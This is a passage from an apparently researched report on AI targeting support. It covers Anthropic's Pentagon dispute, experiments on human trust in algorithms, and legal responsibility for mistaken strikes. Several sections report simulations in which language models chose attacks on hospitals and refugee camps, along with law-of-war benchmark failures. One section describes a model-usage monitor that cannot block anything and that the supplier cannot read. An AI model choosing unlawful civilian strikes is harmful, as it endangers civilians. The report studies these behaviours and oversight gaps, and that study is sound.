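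The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand for now, although they conflict over whether the government violated the Constitution. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems.

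### What Claude did in the Iran war

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Washington Post described a larger role for Claude, reporting that it helped Maven suggest and rank targets.

The two accounts are compatible if Claude searched and summarised the intelligence while Maven handled the map and coordinates. For instance, an officer might ask which sites linked to a missile unit had been active that week. Claude would read the reports and list six places, and Maven would display them. Claude would have influenced which places the officer considered without creating a target in the formal sense. The phrase "points of interest" does not settle the matter, because US officers used the same words in 2022 for locations they passed to Ukrainian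 rocket crews.

Neither newspaper gave an example of a question officers asked Claude or an answer it gave, so it is unclear whether Claude mostly described the data or also recommended what to attack.

Anthropic's terms allowed both kinds of help. Its two limits covered surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare, but the sites were in Iran and a human approved each strike. The company lost its Pentagon business over these limits, though they would not have prevented Claude from helping to choose thousands of targets. Anthropic had left such uses open deliberately. Amodei wrote in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

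Anthropic's limit on surveillance is also narrower than Microsoft's. If US intelligence used Claude to search an archive of millions of foreigners' phone calls, it would not break the limit Anthropic defended, although Microsoft's terms forbid this kind of use.

### Villar's criticism of the line Anthropic drew

Rosa Villar, a doctoral candidate in international law at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (April 2026) that a refusal limited to autonomous weapons wrongly suggests that human approval is the main safeguard. She bases her argument on the legal obligations of the person giving approval. To decide whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, for example, an officer has to know what the civilian is doing at the time and in what circumstances.

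Users of decision support, unlike users of an autonomous weapon, can make this judgement at the right moment, but Villar argues that they judge the wrong thing. The software selects data points as relevant and combines them into a target profile. The officer sees the profile without the context that would give the data meaning, so his approval is a formality. She concludes that keeping a human in the process makes the use of the software look more careful than it is.

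Her description fits some officers' accounts of Lavender, in which the last check on a name was whether the person was male, but it fits Delta poorly because a Ukrainian operator can look at the howitzer before marking it.

The best reply to Villar starts from her own concession that software which only presents information leaves human judgement intact. A target profile does not prevent an officer from opening the video or the intercepted call behind it. Lavender also produced profiles before the war in Gaza, when analysts still had to confirm them with human sources. Approval became a formality in some units because the army decided to drop the checks. On this view, armies should keep thorough validation, and it matters much less whether software made the first suggestion.

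Anthropic's limit also makes sense given Amodei's reason for it. If the model is unreliable, a person who can reject its output will catch some of its mistakes, even if many get through.

This reply answers Villar's claim that profiles prevent judgement, but it does not fix the flaw in Anthropic's terms, which made no distinction between an officer who spent an hour on a target and one who clicked "approve" in ten seconds. Anthropic could have required, for example, that every answer about a possible target link to its source records, or that nobody use Claude to rank people for attack. Such terms would have addressed Villar's concern much better, but the company would have had no way to check whether the military followed them.

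### What a supplier can see on a classified system

Anthropic sees almost nothing of what users do with Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Its role in deployment ends once it supplies the model to the military or a contractor, and it cannot read prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot access the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

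Microsoft had more control over Unit 8200's archive because it ran the servers.

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200's archive | Anthropic and Claude on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Can it read the content? | It does not open customers' files in such reviews | No |
| What does it know about use? | The storage and services the customer consumes | What the Pentagon and its contractors tell it |
| Can it stop the use? | Yes, by disabling the subscription | No |
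| Can it change the product? | Yes, it controls the service | Only by training a new model, which the Pentagon tests first |

These facts weaken both sides' claims in the Anthropic dispute. The Pentagon had little reason to fear that the company would interfere during an operation. But Anthropic could not have known whether an officer was using Claude to monitor Americans, so its two limits depended on the customer's honesty.

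A supplier can still influence a model before handing it over. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model trained to refuse certain requests would presumably refuse them on a classified network as well. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before use, and Lin noted that the Pentagon had not explained why these tests would miss a hidden change. But testers can try only a small share of possible prompts, so the government's worry about later versions had some basis.

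Both companies learned about disputed uses mostly from other people. Smith thanked The Guardian because its outside sources had information that Microsoft could not get without opening its customer's files. Anthropic had to ask how Claude was being used. According to Michael, one of its executives questioned a military use in a conversation with a software vendor, and the Pentagon later cited this as evidence that the company was hostile. Amodei had already told officials that he did not object to that use. Other suppliers will be slower to ask how their products are used if asking can contribute to the loss of their contracts.

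Despite the secrecy, a government inspector with a security clearance could use the risk scores that Claude Gov already records to find the highest-scoring prompts and check them against the contract, without giving the company any view of military operations. The inspector would see only what the monitor had flagged, so someone would also need to read a random sample of the other prompts. This would address the Pentagon's concern about security, but not its objection to accepting a supplier's limits.

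## Experiments on people and language models given targeting tasks

An officer advised by software can show automation bias, by following wrong advice when he could have known better, or algorithm aversion, by rejecting correct advice. Testimony from Gaza, such as one officer's account of 20-second checks, drew most of the public attention to automation bias. Experiments on cadets and soldiers have found less automation bias than critics expected. Researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated wars, and three widely used models each chose to attack civilians in some runs.

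### The Vincennes and the two kinds of mistake

Automation bias includes acting on bad advice from software, which psychologists call an error of commission, and failing to act because the software raised no alarm, which they call an error of omission. An officer makes an error of commission, for example, by approving a strike on a flour warehouse because the software labelled it a rocket store. Staff using Maven may have made an error of omission before the strike on the school in Minab by leaving an old database entry unchecked because no warning appeared.

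Algorithm aversion can also kill civilians. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. Training the crew to be more sceptical of computers would not have prevented this error.

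### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for both mistakes, using a survey built around a recognition task. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The researchers selected this group from a larger sample because its members, like the cadets, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

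Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds. For the five easier aircraft, a careful participant could see enough to identify the side. For the five harder ones, the researchers hid one of the three features completely.

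After answering, participants usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained, and randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The main results come from the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm.

| | Cadets | Public |
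|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change the answer to match right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and following it could not be a mistake. The adjusted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% are about twice as high because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They are the better guide to what happens when software is wrong. On either measure, the cadets were misled by wrong advice less than half as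 often as the public.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the "well-tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A supplier that exaggerated its testing could easily mislead an officer who had the same habit.

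### Whether the cadets really mistrusted the algorithm

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and that the cadets' training did not make them less averse to algorithms. The 44.4% and 45.1% figures are weak evidence for this because they seem to include people who already agreed with the algorithm.

The researchers appear to have counted every easier round in which an algorithm gave the advice, including those in which the cadet's first answer already matched it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave the advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519, close to the paper's total of 516. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice from the algorithm and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

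A rough correction starts with the roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds in which the advice was correct. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, they already agreed with the algorithm in about 199 of these rounds and disagreed in about 59. They switched to the right answer in 29, which leaves about 30 real rejections, or half of the correct advice they disagreed with. By the same calculation, the public rejected about four-fifths of the correct advice they disagreed with (304 of 382 rounds).

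On this estimate, the cadets were less averse than the public, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The estimate depends on the cadets' practice scores, and they may have done worse when timed. If only 65% of their first answers were right, they rejected about two-thirds of the correct advice they disagreed with, still a smaller share than the public did. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the system.

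The practice scores also complicate the finding on automation bias. There were only two possible answers, so the public's 52% was barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses very little by following the algorithm, and hardly fits the idea of a person who could have known better. The adjustment for practice scores should partly correct for this, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

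Other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. The cadets were at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the adjustment did not include nationality. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people first used an AI chatbot between them. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI, but such knowledge can still affect people's willingness to take advice from an algorithm.

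The cadets also differed from targeting staff, in that they had not spent months using a system that was usually right, and misreading a wing tip would not kill anyone. Every chance to change an answer came with advice, so the experiment could not detect errors of omission. It is decent evidence that young people with military training and some knowledge of AI don't automatically follow an algorithm's advice, but it cannot show which part of their education was responsible.

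### Knowledge of AI, and what officers say they trust

The public sample came from an earlier study by two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, using representative samples in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and samples of city dwellers in China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly towards aversion to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, relying on the algorithm too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

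This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. It suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers worse at judging its advice. The evidence on experts is limited, though, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, as did 33 of the 236 cadets.

Senior officers' stated attitudes are more cautious. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of the US Army using an AI system in a large war. Details such as the system's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and civilian casualties varied at random. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

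The officers' trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and trusted it more when it was under international regulation and some human control. Lushenko sees this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But the officers were giving opinions, with no target to accept or reject, and people who sincerely say they would be careful may still approve a target at the end of a long shift.

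Their greater trust in intelligence collection could also be a problem in targeting, because an officer who checks strike recommendations carefully may check the intelligence behind them less carefully.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica of a targeting system

The largest experimental study of soldiers, *Black Box Warfare* (July 2026), used a more realistic task. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted on his blog in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

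*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticizes legal scholars for repeating the opposite assumption until it risks becoming conventional wisdom, but he warns that this is a single study "with clear limitations".

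Comparing how often people approve strikes recommended by a human analyst and by software can't show whether they approve too many. Suppose 80% of soldiers would approve a strike if an analyst recommended it, and 70% would if software did. They trust the software less, but if the target is a school, 70% would still approve an attack on it. To detect automation bias, researchers need to include targets that they know are wrong and that a careful soldier could recognise as wrong.

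The effect of the extra information is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show the reasons for a recommendation, promote more thoughtful evaluation. But if an explanation makes people more willing to approve a recommendation, it helps only when the recommendation is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

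These results conflict less with the testimony from Gaza than they first appear to. Officers there described rapid approval of Lavender's names after their superiors had accepted the list's error rate and dropped most of the checks. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with the operator's psychology. A soldier who would hesitate in an experiment may approve the same strike quickly if his unit's policy is to do so.

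### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

In Australia, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether labels on a video change a decision to shoot (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while controlling a crosshair with a mouse. They played gunners protecting a patrol, whose orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

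Each clip showed an unknown person carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or a phone. The researchers added boxes and labels like those of image detection software to some clips, making some labels correct and others wrong, and left the remaining clips unlabelled. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

The trainees did need help. The article does not give raw error rates, but if its estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, then in the clearer clips of one series the trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera, meaning they would usually have shot that person. A label reading "camera" might have prevented some of these mistakes if the trainees had paid attention to it.

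Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer to trust their own eyes. The researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The analysis also combined clips of weapons with clips of harmless objects, so it could have missed a benefit limited to one type of clip.

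The result probably applies best to systems like Delta, whose users can compare a label with a picture. An officer with a Lavender score has no picture to check it against, so he has to trust the software or find other intelligence.

### Fewer options, less responsibility

People may also check less carefully if they feel that some of the blame will fall on the machine. Dobos and colleagues call this "moral buffering". A 2026 experiment with a civilian task gives some evidence that screen design affects how responsible people feel.

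Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise an autonomous delivery drone in ten videos. In each, the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Simulated AI support greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the last video every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

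Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other three groups, and felt that they had understood less and done less to cause it. These feelings did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. The group with one action also made better and faster decisions, because the software always left the correct action available in the first nine videos. Limiting people to two actions did not improve their decisions.

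A commander who sees one recommended strike and an "approve" button is in a similar position to the group with one action. But participants in that group rejected the action in only 22 of about 700 decisions, and rejecting it did not save the drone. Rejecting a strike usually spares the people at the target, so a commander has a real alternative. The comparison is closer when a missile is approaching and people may die if the commander does nothing. The study measured only how responsible participants felt, which does not determine who is responsible.

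### Three language models in command

Language models add a different risk, because they can propose a whole course of action instead of labelling an object. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a crisis that began in the air. Each country could take three actions per turn for 14 turns, choosing from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each model, divided equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

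The list had five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve soldiers and civilians. Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian targets, which appear to breach the duty of distinction. He counted dual-use strikes separately because they can be lawful, depending on the military gain and the harm to civilians.

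To measure tolerance for civilian harm, he gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks on that type of target. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. He then averaged these values over all the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose. A model that hit three bridges and one hospital would score (3 × 5 + 210) / 4, or about 56.

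| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

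All three models' strikes became more harmful towards the end of the simulations. Averaged over the models, expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Planners who test a model on a single question could miss this increase, because it developed as the countries reacted to one another's attacks. The region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes. LLaMA-3.1 clearly chose more of them than Gemini-2.5, but with only 30 simulations per model, the gaps between GPT-4o and the other two could be due to chance.

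The rates look lower as a share of all actions. Each simulation had 252 actions (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), so civilian strikes were about 1.4% of LLaMA-3.1's actions and 0.4% of Gemini-2.5's. Even the lower rate would be alarming in a staff officer, because there is no lawful reason to order an attack on a refugee camp full of civilians.

The simulation may have encouraged such choices. Half of the listed actions were strikes, and a model given a list of permitted moves that includes "refugee camp" may treat the exercise as a game. No human players took the same test, so it is unclear whether people would have chosen better. The models also ran simulated countries, whereas a model used by a targeting staff would more often summarise reports or rank options given by officers. Drinkall presents the results as a comparison between models, not a forecast of what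 they would do in a war, and warns that the results may not apply to versions adapted for military use.

### Tests from 2026

Developers have since replaced all three models with more capable ones. In March 2026, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Experts in military law marked the legal limits in each scenario. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings, and the researchers designed them so that an attack could make tactical sense and still be illegal.

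The legal compliance score was the number of lawful recommendations divided by the number of occasions on which a legal limit applied. A separate score measured how many of the relevant limits the model mentioned. Having both scores is useful because a model can recommend something lawful by chance, without identifying the alternative as a crime.

The best commercial models maintained what the researchers call "functional compliance". Small models meant for portable hardware did far worse, with violation rates of up to nearly 70%. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios, or compressed a model by storing its numbers less precisely to fit a smaller computer. Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced violations, but this can't be a complete safeguard, since the models Drinkall tested also had to give their reasoning and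 still chose civilian targets.

The researchers chose scenarios full of legal traps, so 70% is not the error rate to expect in ordinary staff work. The gap between large and small models may also partly reflect memorisation of the historical cases. Li and colleagues screened for this, but they could run their more rigorous check only on open models. A commercial model that recognised a disguised battle might have drawn on records of which actions lawyers later condemned. Even so, an army that tests a large model in a data centre and then puts a compressed one on a soldier's tablet should test the compressed version separately.

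*ARMOR 2025* (2026) takes a simpler approach, testing 21 commercial and open models on 519 questions based on the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. Its developers measured how often the models answered correctly and how often they refused. Results varied substantially between models, and the developers report "systematic failures". Such a test can rule out models that do not know the rules, but a model that can define proportionality may still apply it badly to a particular attack.

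### How a headquarters differs from an experiment

The West Point participants gave an answer before they saw any advice. An officer using Maven or Lavender often sees the software's suggestion first and then has to look for reasons to doubt it. This is probably harder, because he has no earlier judgement to return to. Armies could copy the experiment by having an analyst classify some targets before seeing the software's label, though this would take longer.

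Wrong advice was also unusually common in the experiment, at about half the total. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently very accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked hundreds of recommendations from very accurate software without finding a serious mistake has little reason to expect one in the next. The cadets' 8.3% could therefore underestimate the rate for officers who use a good system every day.

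Results from separate tests of people and models cannot simply be combined, because the mistakes a model makes are likely to be the ones that people find hard to spot. If a model proposed an unlawful strike 1% of the time and officers accepted 8% of its mistakes, multiplying the two rates would give fewer than one unlawful strike per thousand proposals. But if the model and the officer rely on the same outdated record, the officer might accept nearly all of the model's mistakes.

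All these experiments also leave out the number of targets, which Shereshevsky considers the greater danger. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that armies have often spared lawful targets only because they could not find and attack them all. Software could remove that limit, so destruction could be far greater even if officers judged every target correctly. Shereshevsky accepts that this argument is theoretical and an army in a bitter urban war might cause similar destruction without the software.

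Armies could learn more from tests during their own exercises. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags to see whether staff notice. Exercise organisers could similarly add target nominations they know to be wrong, such as a school with an outdated military label, and count how many reach the commander. They could then repeat the test with twice as many targets and half as much time. They would also need to include correct nominations that look doubtful, because otherwise a staff that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

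## Who is responsible for a strike that software recommended

When a wrong nomination passes every check and civilians die, lawyers ask separately whether the state broke the law and whether any person committed a crime. The answers often differ, so a state can owe compensation for a strike even if no court would convict anyone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. They were discussing weapon systems, but the point applies equally to software that only recommends targets.

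### An invented strike on a midwife's house

Suppose an army at war with a neighbouring state uses software to find enemy command posts in a town. The software scores each house from 0 to 100, based on the phones and vehicles that surveillance has recorded there. A midwife's house scores 74. Cars stop outside at all hours, and a phone connects there every night. The army's database lists the phone as an enemy major's, but the major sold it three years ago.

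Six people contributed to what followed. The officer who maintained the phone records knew that thousands of entries were years out of date and had told her superiors. The software's developer had measured its errors and stated in the manual that three in ten houses scoring between 70 and 80 were not command posts. But he had given every house above the threshold the same red marker, with no score or date beside it. A colonel had lowered the threshold from 80 to 70 a week earlier because headquarters wanted more targets.

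An analyst then had 400 nominations to check in an eight-hour shift. He spent a minute on this one, saw a house at the right coordinates and confirmed it. He would have needed 15 minutes to find the previous week's drone video, which showed women carrying babies out of the door. The army's lawyer read "command post" and "no civilians expected" in the target folder and cleared the strike. A general approved it the same evening. The bomb killed the midwife and six other civilians.

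### The duty to verify, and the reasonable commander

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practicable given the military and humanitarian circumstances. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) compares a patrol that returns fire in an ambush with a headquarters that chooses when and where to strike. The headquarters has to be surer of its target. The house would still have been there a day later, so the general could feasibly have watched the video first, and attacking without doing so breached Article 57.

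The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly though wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. But a reasonable commander also considers information he could have obtained. The general in the invented case cannot defend himself by saying that nobody showed him the video, because he could have asked for it.

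No treaty expresses the required certainty as a number. Sari and Evans point out that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The midwife's score of 74 was not a probability, but the manual implied a 70% chance that a house with such a score was a command post. Whether that could ever be enough depends on what else the staff could have checked.

The proportionality rule applies only when planners expect an attack to harm civilians, as Sari and Evans explain. The mistaken estimate of "no civilians expected" therefore meant that nobody had to weigh the military gain against civilian lives, and verification was the main safeguard left.

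Sari and Evans describe two ways a commander may lawfully rely on software under these rules. He can have good reason to believe that the system itself verifies targets to the standard the law requires, or his staff can review its output by hand, which gives up much of the speed the army bought it for. He doesn't have to test the system himself if he can rely on experts who have. Sari and Evans write that attacking without either kind of reassurance would be "no better than flipping a coin". The comparison is too harsh for software that is right seven times in ten, but a commander who has never asked about the error rate doesn't know whether his software is more accurate than chance.

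Sari and Evans take their own example from a training card by the British government's defence laboratory, which calls a similar strike a "tragic outcome". They object to the phrase, arguing that the commander broke the law if he did not understand the recommendation and ignored other available information.

### Why the state can be liable when nobody is guilty

A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations and counts in law as its own. The general is an organ of the state, so his conduct counts as the state's even if he exceeded his orders. Pacholska (2022) stresses in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that his state of mind is in principle irrelevant. *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a legal guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, adds that a mistake of fact is not in itself an excuse.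 The staff skipped a feasible check, so the state is responsible for the strike.

A war crime also requires a guilty mind. The International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires proof of intent and knowledge under its treaty, the Rome Statute. Hathaway and Khan (2024) explain in *"Mistakes" in War* that the charge fails if the defendant honestly believed the target was military, even if that belief was unreasonable. None of the six people in the invented case knew that the house was a civilian home, so the court probably could not convict any of them.

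In 2015, a US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 staff and patients. The US military disciplined sixteen service members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that none of them had known they were striking a hospital. Hathaway and Khan treat the attack as an honest but unreasonable mistake, since the people involved had failed to take feasible precautions.

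Soldiers who kill by mistake have more legal protection than other people who do. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, although the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military transport. The men had no right to shoot down military aircraft either, so the mistake did not help them. A regular soldier has the right to attack military targets, so an honest mistake about the target usually protects him from a murder charge and from prosecution at the ICC.

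Other courts have applied a less strict test. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", and the ICRC takes the same view. A reckless attacker knows there is a real risk that the people he attacks are civilians and accepts it, so carelessness alone is not enough. Hathaway and Khan argue that this standard applies generally, and that the Rome Statute's test is stricter because the ICC is a court of last resort.

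Substantial case law supports counting recklessness as intent in war crimes, but the point is not settled. After its 2015 airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, the US military wrote that people typically reserve the label "war crimes" for intentional acts. The legal scholar Jens Ohlin worries that if recklessness counts as intent, a commander who foresees civilian deaths in a lawful attack would be guilty too. He would prefer a new, separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

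| How the civilians came to be attacked | Is the state liable? | Has anyone committed a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| The staff made every feasible check and were still wrong | Probably not, though this is disputed | No |
| The staff honestly believed the target was military but skipped a feasible check | Yes | No, though military law may punish neglect of duty |
| Someone knew of a serious risk that the target was civilian and accepted it | Yes | Yes under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, generally no under the Rome Statute |
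| Someone knew the target was civilian and attacked it anyway | Yes | Yes |

Pacholska gives a hypothetical case for the first row. Villagers flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and run towards an army base. The base's software flags them as a threat, human sentries agree, and the commander orders his troops to fire. If he had no other feasible way to check, she considers it defensible to say that he broke no rule and his state owes nothing. Other scholars read the duty of distinction as objective, so any attack on civilians breaches it. Pacholska's reading has modest support in case law and in the official positions of several states, including Israel and the United States.

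On her reading, the villagers' families have no right to compensation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) discusses a possible remedy, the "war torts" proposed by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. Her proposal would hold the state responsible for harm by autonomous weapons when no individual is guilty. There is a good case for extending it to decision support, because the families' loss is the same whether or not a person approved the attack.

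Even clear liability can do little for the families. States often pay them without admitting a breach, and the family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq received a letter with no explanation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state can hold all the evidence of its responsibility and disclose none of it to its own public.

### What each person knew and could have changed

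| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records officer | Thousands of entries were out of date | Could have marked the old entries; had already warned her superiors | Little, though the superiors who ignored her may face discipline |
| Developer | Three in ten houses with such scores were not command posts | Could have shown the score, the age of the data and the error rate on the screen | At most a civil or contract claim |
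| Colonel who lowered the threshold | The error rate, if he had read the manual | Could have kept the threshold at 80 or assigned more analysts | Discipline; a charge of recklessness is conceivable |
| Analyst | Almost nothing about this house | Could have looked for the video and fallen behind on the other nominations | Discipline for neglect of duty |
| Lawyer | What the folder said | Could have asked where the label came from and how old it was | Professional discipline at most |
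| General | How many nominations his staff processed each day | Could have asked for the video, delayed the strike or cut the number of targets | Discipline; a charge of recklessness if he knew how poor the checks were |

The records officer has real counterparts. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former target analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who says analysts routinely warned senior staff that entries had gone years without review, although the rules required a new check every three to five years. Such a warning protects the person who gives it and makes it harder for the recipient to claim an honest and reasonable mistake, an argument Woodcock and Dorsey apply to Minab.

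Sari and Evans note that companies have no duty to make their products comply with the law of armed conflict, because that duty falls on the state that uses them. The developer's decision to put the same red marker on every house did more to cause the seven deaths than anything the lawyer did, but it probably didn't break that law. An army that wants scores and dates on the screen has to require them in the contract.

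Just Security noted of Minab that a legal review cannot expose a wrong label if the lawyer works from the same label. The article in *JUSTICE* that defends the Israeli army's procedures states that the army's legal advisers verify the facts as well as the law. In the invented case, the lawyer would have needed access to the phone records and the video to verify the facts.

The colonel is the hardest of the six to judge. He never saw the house or ordered anyone to attack it, but if he had read the manual, he knew more about the risk than anyone else in the army. If the lower threshold added 100 houses, about 30 of them would be misidentified. He could say that any one house was probably a command post, but he could be practically certain that the full list included civilian homes.

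Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if he is aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that 30 wrong houses in every hundred fit that description. The colonel would reply that he expected the analysts to remove them, which is a good answer unless he knew that they had about a minute to check each house. It would also help him that, as Hathaway and Khan found, courts examine war crimes one incident at a time and the law has no mechanism for errors that a whole system produces.

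*The conduct of hostilities, attack effects and criminal accountability* (2024) explains that war crimes in the choice of targets nearly always depend on the attacker's conduct rather than the result. The seven deaths are therefore only evidence of how the colonel decided. If he was reckless, he was just as reckless about the 70 houses that were command posts.

### Why command responsibility rarely fits

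"Command responsibility" has two senses. Perry World House uses it to mean a commander's duty to have targets verified, whatever technology his staff use. The criminal doctrine is narrower. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that his forces committed if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine requires a crime by someone under the general's command, so carelessness alone is not enough to convict him, even though "should have known" is close to negligence. The analyst's honest mistake is not a war crime, and software cannot commit one. A prosecutor therefore could not use the records officer's complaints or the manual's error rate to convict the general under Article 28, however clearly they should have alarmed him. The article would apply if analysts had approved strikes on houses they believed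 to be civilian to meet a quota, and the general had ignored reports of it.

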